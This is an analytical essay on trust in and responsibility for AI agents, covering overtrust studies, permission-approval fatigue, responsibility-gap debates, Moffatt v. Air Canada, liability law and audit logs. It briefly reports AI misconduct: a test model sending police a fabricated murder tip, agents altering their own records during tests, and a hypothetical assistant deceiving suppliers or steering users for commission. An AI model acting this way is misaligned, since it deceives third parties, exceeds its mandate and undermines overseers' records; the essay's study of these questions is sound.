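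Spiekermann's test is how people react to failure. A driver is disappointed when the car breaks down on the way to Trier, but we feel betrayed when a friend lets us down. Spiekermann also asked how precisely people spell out what they expect. People don't give their friends a list of what friends do, and the request "get me a better phone contract" leaves almost as much unsaid. Spiekermann thought the hardest cases involve commitment or actions that nobody has precisely specified, and the phone assistant may involve both.

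Matthias was interested in how a robot could earn trust. Trust in its values would require the robot to be aligned with its individual user, so that it treated the user as an "end" in Kant's sense, someone whose purposes matter in themselves. Matthias doubted that the technology industry could provide this under its present economic structures.

Fisher's questions don't require the machine to care about anyone. A cash machine benefits its customers without being committed to them. But somebody has to decide who "we" are, because a loan scorer can work well for the bank and badly for applicants. Similarly, a phone assistant that deceives a small supplier may work very well for its user.

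### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

People who trust a doctor or a driver count on more than past performance. Sifakis argues that they expect a professional to know the common rules and be bound by them, since breaking the rules could cost that person their reputation or freedom. A machine has neither to lose, and "it does not make sense to put a machine in jail". Combined with Spiekermann's distinction, this gives an argument that people can only rely on machines:

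1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect them to be committed to treating you properly.
2. Only a being that has something at stake, and that others can punish, can be committed.
3. A machine has nothing at stake and nobody can punish it.
4. So people can rely on a machine, but it is a mistake to trust one.

Sifakis concludes that the organisations that develop, deploy and operate AI systems are responsible for harm, but allows that certified capabilities can be a basis for trust, as they are with a driving licence.

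The weakest part of the argument is the claim about punishment. A neighbour who waters your plants only because you would otherwise sue is reliable at best. We think of people as committed when they would do the right thing even if nobody could find out. A defender could drop the claim about punishment and say only that a committed being must care about something. That is more plausible, but the argument then depends on whether machines can care, which is as hard to settle as whether they are conscious.

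One could also reply that the company behind the machine has a lot at stake. Passengers who say they trust a plane mostly mean that they trust the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that people do not trust the machine itself, and trust in the company is justified only as far as its incentives lead it to act responsibly.

A third reply is that the dispute is about the meaning of "trust". If capacity trust counts as trust, people trust machines every day. This seems right, but the argument still has a practical lesson. Sifakis points out that when a person passes a driving test, we assume they are also aware of other drivers' intentions and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. An AI that passed the same test would not have shown either ability. We therefore need more evidence about a machine than about a person before relying on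 it to the same extent.

### Following a robot through smoke

In practice, people sometimes rely on machines with much less evidence. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a Georgia Tech paper by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes a test of whether people would follow a rescue robot after seeing it fail. Forty-two volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

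The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just watched it lose its way. In smaller trials, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

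The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered, including that the volunteers may have been polite, thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study, or known they were in no real danger. *The Development of Overtrust* reports that people had not followed a faulty robot in the team's earlier virtual experiments, where there was no physical danger.

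*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual experiment in which 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit if it had made no mistakes, and 60% if it had made one. When participants also saw a crowd running the other way, these figures fell to 45% and under 12%. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 study, adds that attempts to confirm the team's simulations with physical robots have had mixed results. These figures are too limited to predict how people behave in real fires, but they suggest that people often keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail once.

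### Supervising AI agents

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including repaying a credit card, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. They also said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. The study counted this trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one.

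On the three high-risk tasks, all of which had flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants had calibrated trust, depending on the task and group. On the three low-risk tasks, which had good plans, the figure was between 75% and 97%. Both results reflect the same behaviour: most people trusted whatever plan they saw. The overall average was 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six plans.

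The measure is sometimes harsh. The credit-card plan was imperfect, but it succeeded 78% of the time when the agent carried it out without human involvement. People who trusted it were therefore usually right about the outcome, but He and colleagues still counted them as miscalibrated.

Taking part in the planning or the execution did not make people's trust better calibrated. It did sometimes improve the results. Letting people correct the agent's actions, for example, raised the success rate on a trip-planning task from about 5% to over 20%. But people who could edit perfect plans tended to make them worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents, though people's readiness to accept a plausible plan may have changed much less.

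Newer agents make mistakes that are harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to supervise a coding agent on six tasks each. The researchers had planted the agent's mistakes. The code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks despite a defect in two. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

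Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence gave almost no warning of failure. Time spent on the task was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

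Asking people to approve each action may work even less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the agent asked to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

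Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Developers protecting their own code might refuse more often, but the decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes. Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, which is weak evidence by itself because most requests are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the product presents, perhaps because a plan is worth thinking about.

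Users can approve fewer of an agent's steps without supervising it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but also interrupt it more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. Some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they could miss silent defects.

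### The developer as a third party

Someone who hires a human assistant mainly has to judge that person, but *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* points out that using an AI agent always involves at least one third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's.

Suppose one network charges £15 a month and another offers the same service for £16 but pays the assistant's developer £30 for each new customer. If the assistant picks the second network, the user loses £12 a year and will probably never notice, because the new contract works. A hundred such switches would increase the user's trust. The assistant passes Fisher's first test but fails the second, and someone would have to compare its choices with the other available offers to discover the failure.

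The developer can also change the agent. In 2023 an update to Replika, a companion chatbot, added safeguards against erotic role play and replaced the underlying language model, and many users were reportedly devastated. An update to a phone assistant is unlikely to cause grief, but the user's trust may then rest on fifty purchases made with a version that no longer exists. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* asks developers to be clear about how long they will support an agent and what its limitations are, to let users take their data elsewhere, and to accept a duty of care to people who invest emotionally or financially in it.

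A bank that buys a loan-scoring system from another company also depends on the developer, but unlike the phone user, it can test the system on thousands of its own past loans and negotiate the terms.

### Explanation, certification and repair

Explanations can show users where an agent might be wrong, but they can also just make the agent more persuasive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

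Explanations are more useful for calibrating trust when the user can check them. "This contract is £4 a month cheaper but ties you in for two years" gives the user facts to look up and a reason to object, whereas "This contract suits you best" can only reassure. A symbolic agent can also report the beliefs and rules it actually used. A language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so users do better to check its statements about the contract than its explanations of its own reasoning.

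Certification gives people the benefit of tests they could never run themselves. A good certificate for the shopping assistant would list the 95% and the 70% separately. But Matthias argued that certification can support only trust in a process, and a certificate based on proof covers only the properties someone specified. A certificate also applies only to the version the certifier tested, which the developer may replace a month later. Researchers are still far from agreeing on what to certify. According to HIVEMIND, the organisers of the Munich workshop suggested shared benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and the discussion showed how hard these would be to create, since trustworthiness covers so many things.

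After a failure, both the agent and the user's trust in it may need repair. The 2019 working group on this subject thought that robots should explain what went wrong and must not repeat the mistake. It also suggested that people might regain trust by helping to fix the problem, for instance by pushing a stuck robot free, though earlier research had found that people in Japan thought only experts should do this. An explanation and a fix may be enough if the phone assistant misread a tariff. But if it chose a worse contract for the commission, the developer has betrayed the user, and a software update does little to make up for that.

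Trust can also recover when the agent has not improved. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's first attempt at the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly since that failure. One success seems to have been enough to make participants less careful, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the 11 cases came from just six people.

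Feedback on results may help more. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% before this feedback to 51% after it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, however, and their confidence was no better calibrated. A phone assistant could give similar feedback by showing its user, a few months after each switch, whether the bills matched its forecast.

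## Responsibility and accountability

Suppose the phone assistant cancels the old contract too early, the new provider turns the user down, and the user, a plumber, loses the number that customers have been ringing for twenty years. Whose fault is this, and who should pay? Those questions may have different answers, because people use "responsible" in at least four ways:

- *Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever brought the loss about. The assistant's cancellation did, and so did the plumber's request.
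- *Moral responsibility*, as most of this debate uses the term, belongs to anyone who deserves blame or praise for the outcome.
- *Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable party to explain the outcome and bear its consequences.
- *Legal liability* is an obligation that a court can enforce, usually by ordering someone to pay.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives examples of how causing something differs from being responsible for it. A hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit has caused it but is not to blame. A ship's captain is responsible for everything that happens on board, including things the captain did not cause. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also distinguishes blame from a moral duty to compensate. If your well-behaved dog slips its lead and breaks a neighbour's vase, you should probably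 pay for the vase even if nobody should blame you.

### How a responsibility gap could arise

When an ordinary machine causes harm, people know who is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates the usual rule with a candle. If you use the candle properly and burn down your house, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains that by specifying what a machine will do, the manufacturer transfers control of it, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

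Machines that learn upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, missing an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after it had changed its own settings. The general argument goes like this:

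1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The manufacturer of a machine that learns in use cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The operator often cannot either, because the machine is too fast to supervise or has information that the operator lacks.
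4. The machine itself is not a suitable thing to blame.
5. So when such a machine does harm, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias says little about the fourth premise, but Sparrow defends it at length in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It made no targeting error and had reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

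Sparrow doubts that anyone can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous military aircraft attacks the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and the more the system learns for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery, but Sparrow thinks this makes the commander responsible only if the weapon is merely unpredictable, not if it really chooses its own targets. No one can punish the machine unless it can suffer in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow's closest human comparison is the child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's full control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

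Sparrow adds the premise that respect for an enemy in war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would instead have to change its moral practice and its laws.

The premise about manufacturers requires too much foresight. Matthias notes in a footnote that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, but dismisses this because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a machine won't go wrong. People are routinely responsible for risks they can predict only statistically. A company that expects its assistant to cut off about 300 customers a year can't name them in advance, but it can decide whether to add a guardrail. Matthias partly accepts this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate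 warnings.

Sparrow's argument against blaming the commander depends on machines making choices, and on this meaning more than that they are hard to predict. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which they choose "must remain somewhat mysterious". Anyone who shares Fenoglio's view that agents only carry out delegated human action will hold the commander responsible for the aircraft, just as for the artillery.

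### Critics of the gap

Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, because the system is autonomous. If an engineer deploys a self-driving vehicle without seriously trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, the engineer deserves blame for not taking care, despite being unable to predict or control what the vehicle did. Someone who knows that the risk is high, or who wants the harm to happen, is also to blame. So a gap can arise only where everyone took reasonable care. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to say what careful behaviour would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one.

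This challenge eliminates many cases. The remaining ones seem similar to one of Matthias's own examples, in which a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. We don't usually think such ordinary accidents threaten morality.

Nobody knows how much care is reasonable for an agent on the open internet, or whether testing 25 scenarios is enough. The engineer in Königs's example made almost no effort, so that case is easy to judge. If a developer ran thousands of tests but missed one kind of web page, we may be unable to tell whether anyone was careless. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a gap with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Roughly,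 the first occurs when people cannot work out who is responsible, and the second when the wrong party has control. Better records would help with the first, while the second requires changes to the system or to who runs it.

Other critics deny that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects this assumption, which pessimists share with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. People do change whom they hold to account as technology changes, but that doesn't show that the new practice is fair to the people it blames, which was Matthias's concern. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) mentions Christian List's proposal that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. The comparison helps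 our plumber less than it seems to, because the assistant, unlike a company, has no money or directors.

Königs also argues that gaps would not matter much if they did exist. A company that has to pay for every lost phone number has a reason to prevent the losses whether or not anyone blames it, so gaps need not encourage harmful behaviour by letting people hide behind their machines. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about the word “gap”, since Königs had already said that if a gap is by definition a problem, the right conclusion is that gaps do not exist.

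Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. Some moral choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the people who have to make them suffer psychologically. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare them. That might help a doctor who has to ration ventilators, but the argument doesn't cover a phone company that lost the plumber's number because it saved money on testing, since that choice wasn't tragic.

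### Keeping people in control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people should design autonomous systems to prevent the responsibility gap. They set two conditions for *meaningful human control*, neither of which requires a person to operate the system directly. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own responsibility for its effects. The idea began in the debate on autonomous weapons, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies it to cars.

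The phone assistant fails the tracking condition if the plumber wants to keep the number and the assistant doesn't take this into account. It could fail the tracing condition even if everyone involved is competent, because the developer's engineers may understand only the model, the company offering the assistant may understand only how phone numbers move between networks, and the plumber may understand neither.

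Asking a person to approve each action would not be enough to meet these conditions. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's permission study approved a clearly dangerous command, so their approval gave them control in name only. Sparrow had a related worry that armies will be under pressure to drop human approval for weapons, because it slows the weapons down and needs a communications link that an enemy can attack. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

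Meaningful human control is a sensible aim for designers, but it is hard to check. Establishing tracking requires knowing how the assistant would behave if the facts or the user's reasons were different, which is difficult in an open environment. Designers also have to decide whose reasons count, since the plumber may want a discount that depends on deceiving the phone company. Where the conditions clearly fail, though, they help answer Königs's challenge, because a company that releases an agent nobody adequately understands has not taken reasonable care.

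### Measuring each party's share

When several people contributed to a harm, it is natural to ask how much each contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure. Ordinarily, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, nobody causes the result of an election that ends 11–0, because no single vote makes a difference. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before one party's act became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, and the act was a cause at all, its degree of responsibility is

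1/(k + 1).

In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's choice became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0 because they did not cause the victory.

In the plumber's case, the developer released a model that sometimes cancels too early. The *deployer*, the company that offers the assistant to the public, turned off the step that required approval before a cancellation. The plumber also opted out of approvals. Each party's degree of responsibility depends on how these three mistakes combined.

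| How the harm came about | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals stop only if both the deployer and the user turn them off, so all three mistakes were necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either the deployer or the user can turn approvals off alone | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one of three mistakes would have been enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the middle row, *k* is 1 because better behaviour by the deployer would have saved the number only if the plumber had also left approvals on. Better behaviour by the developer would have been enough by itself. The last row applies to a different kind of harm, such as the plumber's home address reaching advertisers because the developer's default, the deployer's settings and a box the plumber ticked each allowed it. Two of the parties would have had to act differently before the third party's choice mattered.

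The most useful lesson is in the top row, where three parties failed. Each could have prevented the loss alone, so none can excuse itself by blaming the other two.

The measure can also reflect unequal power. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which two voters, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3, both back the winner. The larger voter's degree of responsibility is 1. The smaller voter's is 1/2, because its votes become decisive if the larger voter changes how it votes, for example by splitting its votes 4–4.

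Dividing a bill for damages this way would be a mistake, because the degrees need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, they add up to 6. In the bottom row of the table, a fourth careless party would reduce everyone's degree to 1/4, even though nobody had behaved any better. The result also depends on how someone describes the events, so each side in a lawsuit would prefer the description that helped its case. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's arriving first. A description that includes only the throws gives Suzy a degree of 1/2, while one that includes whose rock hit the bottle can give her 1.

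### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern define a party's *degree of blame* as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that one rifle has a live bullet and the rest have blanks. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

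Suppose the plumber opted out of approvals believing that the deployer would still require them for cancellations, so opting out would make no difference. Judged by this belief, the plumber's degree of blame is 0. But if the screen had shown that opting out covers cancellations and that the assistant gets 1 in 50 of them wrong, the plumber should have expected the choice to be decisive 2% of the time, which gives a degree of blame of 0.02. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to use what someone believed or what they ought to have believed. They note that a lawyer might argue for the latter against a doctor who prescribed a drug without checking its well-known side effects.

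Beckers makes awareness a condition of responsibility. A party is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that another available action would have made the outcome less likely. This test can leave nobody responsible when the outcome seems certain. For example, if two assassins shoot the same victim, each convinced that the other will shoot anyway, neither believes that holding fire would save the victim. Beckers regards this result as unacceptable, and so also holds a party responsible for not choosing an alternative that would leave the outcome equally likely but make the party less likely to be its cause.

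This extra clause would apply to a deployer that argued that turning off approvals on its side changed nothing because the plumber had already opted out. The deployer could have left approvals on without making the loss any more likely.

The condition is less good at dealing with ignorance. Beckers's formal definition uses the probabilities that a party actually assigned, so a developer that ran no tests, and assumed that its model never cancels early, might escape responsibility. A developer that tested carefully and found a small risk would not. For companies it seems better to use what they should have known, as Chockler and Halpern allow. (Beckers's definition can also apply to an AI system itself, because it treats responsibility as something weaker than blame. That could help an agent choose between actions, but it gives the plumber no one to complain to.)

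### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

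The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for the whole website, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

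Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the case an incremental development because earlier law already dealt with pre-programmed automated tools, although people often cite it as a landmark. The decision clearly rejects a company's attempt to blame its own chatbot. The CMA's guidance for UK businesses similarly treats a firm's agent like an employee.

*Moffatt* settles much less about agents that act. The chatbot supplied false information, but Moffatt bought the tickets. The chatbot also spoke for the airline on the airline's own website. The phone assistant acts for its user on other companies' websites, so calling it "part of the website" would not tell us who is responsible. If the assistant gets the plumber a discount by inventing a rival offer, *Moffatt* does not settle whether the phone company has a claim against the plumber, the deployer or the developer.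 The case had one defendant, and the tribunal did not consider how a company that builds a chatbot and one that uses it should share the cost.

The ruling also gives little guidance on how much care is enough. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and did not explain why customers should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot. It relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that presented test results and clear terms might do better. In any case, this tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

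### A tip that nobody meant to send

The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in 2026 is a harder case, even though only one company was involved. Anthropic built the model and designed and ran the test, so no deployer or outside user shared responsibility. Giving the model live internet access and letting it invent tasks for random pages were each necessary for the tip to be sent. Leaving form submission off the list of banned actions was also necessary, if the model would have obeyed such a ban. Each of these choices has a degree of responsibility of 1.

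Whether Anthropic meets Beckers's condition of awareness depends on how one describes the outcome. Anthropic had evidently considered that a model might do something unwanted on someone else's website, because it wrote a list of banned actions, but probably nobody there had imagined that a model would invent a witness statement about a murder. The definition does not specify which description to use. The broader one seems fairer, because someone who sends an agent to random websites should expect surprises, even if they cannot predict which ones.

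Legal liability is harder to establish here than in *Moffatt*. The police did not rely on the tip and lost little by it, so a claim for negligent misrepresentation would probably fail. The offence of making a false report usually requires a person who knew that the report was false. But the duty to explain remains even without legal liability. Although Anthropic eventually explained what had happened, until then the police could not tell from the tip that a machine had written it.

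### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The bill does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts may struggle with foreseeability when autonomous systems behave unpredictably. The bill prevents developers from blaming the AI itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is much closer to Matthias's argument.

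The European Union's new Product Liability Directive largely avoids the responsibility gap for some harms, because it makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts may consider a product's ability to go on learning when they decide whether it was defective. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes the claimant's case excessively difficult to prove.

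But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses. It would help someone whose care robot broke their arm, though probably not the plumber, who lost customers. Many of the harms that language-model agents can cause, such as signing a bad contract, are purely financial, so victims will have to rely on contract law, consumer law and negligence.

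The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they do harm, and many of its duties depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for a loan scorer because the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the provider knows from the start that it must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight.

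A general agent has no such fixed purpose. Suppose a small firm asks a general office assistant to sort job applications, which is also a high-risk use. Under the Act, a firm that changes a general system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties, although it may know almost nothing about how the model works. The case is harder when nobody chose the purpose. The firm might ask its assistant to "sort out my inbox", and the assistant might rank the applicants it found there. Intended purpose is a reasonable basis for regulating applications, but an agent can move into a high-risk use partway through a routine task.

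Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, starts from what an agent can do. This approach fits the phone assistant better than a list of purposes would. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, for instance by restricting an agent's tools and data, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users act responsibly. Because it is voluntary, it does not entitle anyone to compensation, though a court might one day use it as evidence of reasonable care.

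### Logs, identities and permissions

All these rules require someone to find out what happened. For an agent, that takes three kinds of record.

An *action log* lists what the agent did and when. A useful entry for the plumber's cancellation would include the model version, the instructions in force, the page or message the agent had just read, the request it sent to the phone company and the reply. The software that connects the agent to its tools should write the log, rather than the agent, because agents have altered records during tests. A log can show that the agent never checked whether the new contract was active, but it cannot reliably show why.

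An *agent identity* is a credential that shows other parties which agent they are dealing with and who operates it. At present, an agent may log in with its user's password, which engineers call impersonation, and the other party can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent presents its own credential and proof that it acts for the user. OAuth, a standard that many websites use to manage access, already supports both impersonation and delegation. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards, has a group working on trust and identity for agents.

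A *record of delegated authority* lists what the principal has allowed the agent to do. The plumber's record might allow the assistant to sign contracts of up to £20 a month until 30 June, but not to cancel anything without approval. If the plumber's own software has signed this record cryptographically, the phone company can check it before acting and refuse the cancellation. The record would also help settle disputes, because a user who regrets a contract has a motive to deny authorising it, and a deployer has a motive to claim that the user did.

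Banks have long kept comparable records of loan decisions. US lenders, for example, must generally keep a consumer's application for 25 months and be able to give specific reasons for a refusal. The table compares what the two kinds of record must contain.

| What an investigator needs | Loan decision | Phone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The information used | The application and credit file on one date | Every page and message it read, some of which may since have changed |
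| The rule applied | One version of the model and a cut-off | The model, its instructions, its tools and anything it remembered about the user |
| The authority for it | The bank's lending policy | The user's permission, perhaps from months earlier |
| What happened | Approval or refusal | A series of actions, partly recorded in other companies' systems |
| A way to check it | Run the same data again, usually with the same score | Run it again, perhaps with a different choice |

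The bank itself holds nearly everything in the middle column. The phone assistant's records are scattered among the developer, the deployer, the user and two phone companies, and each may have reasons not to share them. Legal duties do not match this difference well. The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, which include the loan scorer but probably not a consumer's phone assistant, even though the assistant's actions are much harder to reconstruct.

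Keeping more records creates a security risk, because a full log of the assistant's work would contain the plumber's messages, bank details and location, making it a good target for thieves. A log is also useless if nobody reads it, and an identity scheme doesn't help on websites that accept anonymous forms, as police tip lines have good reason to do.

It may be impossible to begin assigning blame without records, though records do not settle how much anyone deserves. In the middle row of the earlier table, the deployer and the plumber each had a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because both had turned approvals off. If only the deployer had done so, its degree would be 1 and the plumber's would be 0. Telling these two cases apart requires a record of who changed the approval setting.

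## Many agents acting for many people

The plumber's assistant dealt with phone companies' ordinary websites. If the companies and most of their customers also use agents, interactions between the agents can cause harm even if each agent does what its principal asked.

Some researchers in multi-agent systems argue that ethics has always concerned relations among several parties, and that AI ethics looks at too few of them. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) uses "ethics in the small" for the study of one agent's decisions. Much of that work concerns dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where someone must choose between letting a runaway tram kill five people and diverting it to kill one. Chopra and Singh call opinion surveys about such cases "little more than parlor games", and point out that driving schools teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel,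 not how to resolve grand dilemmas. They also discuss Jean Valjean, who steals bread to feed his sister's family in *Les Misérables*. They blame the society that left him only the choice of stealing or letting the family starve, and pass no judgement on Valjean himself.

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, make the same complaint about research on bias, which usually examines how one algorithm treats people. In *From Machine Ethics to Internet Ethics*, Murukannaiah and Singh (2020) give an example of what this can miss. The households in a neighbourhood agree to run their washing machines at different times to reduce peak electricity demand. A 3 a.m. slot is unfair if the same obliging households always get it because others exaggerate their needs, but nobody could tell this by examining one machine.

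### Principals, agents and norms

These researchers study *sociotechnical systems*, which consist of people, organisations, their software agents and the norms between them. A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in the system, and a *principal* is a stakeholder who acts in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, the doctor and nurse are principals, while the patient is usually only a stakeholder.

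Each agent acts for a principal and needs to know that person's values, which can depend on the situation. Murukannaiah and colleagues imagine Charlie, who is visually impaired. He puts safety before privacy when he travels, so his agent sends pictures of his surroundings to friends. If a trusted friend is travelling with him, the agent doesn't need to do this.

A norm in this model is something that one party owes or allows another in given circumstances. Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2023), in *Ethics in Multiagent Systems*, give these examples:

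- *Commitment*: people in a meeting are committed to one another to keep their phones silent.
- *Prohibition*: a library prohibits visitors from answering calls in the silent reading area.
- *Authorisation*: the library authorises its staff to make personal calls during lunch hours.

Each norm specifies both parties, so it also determines who is entitled to complain. A *sanction* is a reaction to someone keeping or breaking a norm, such as praise, a scowl or a fine.

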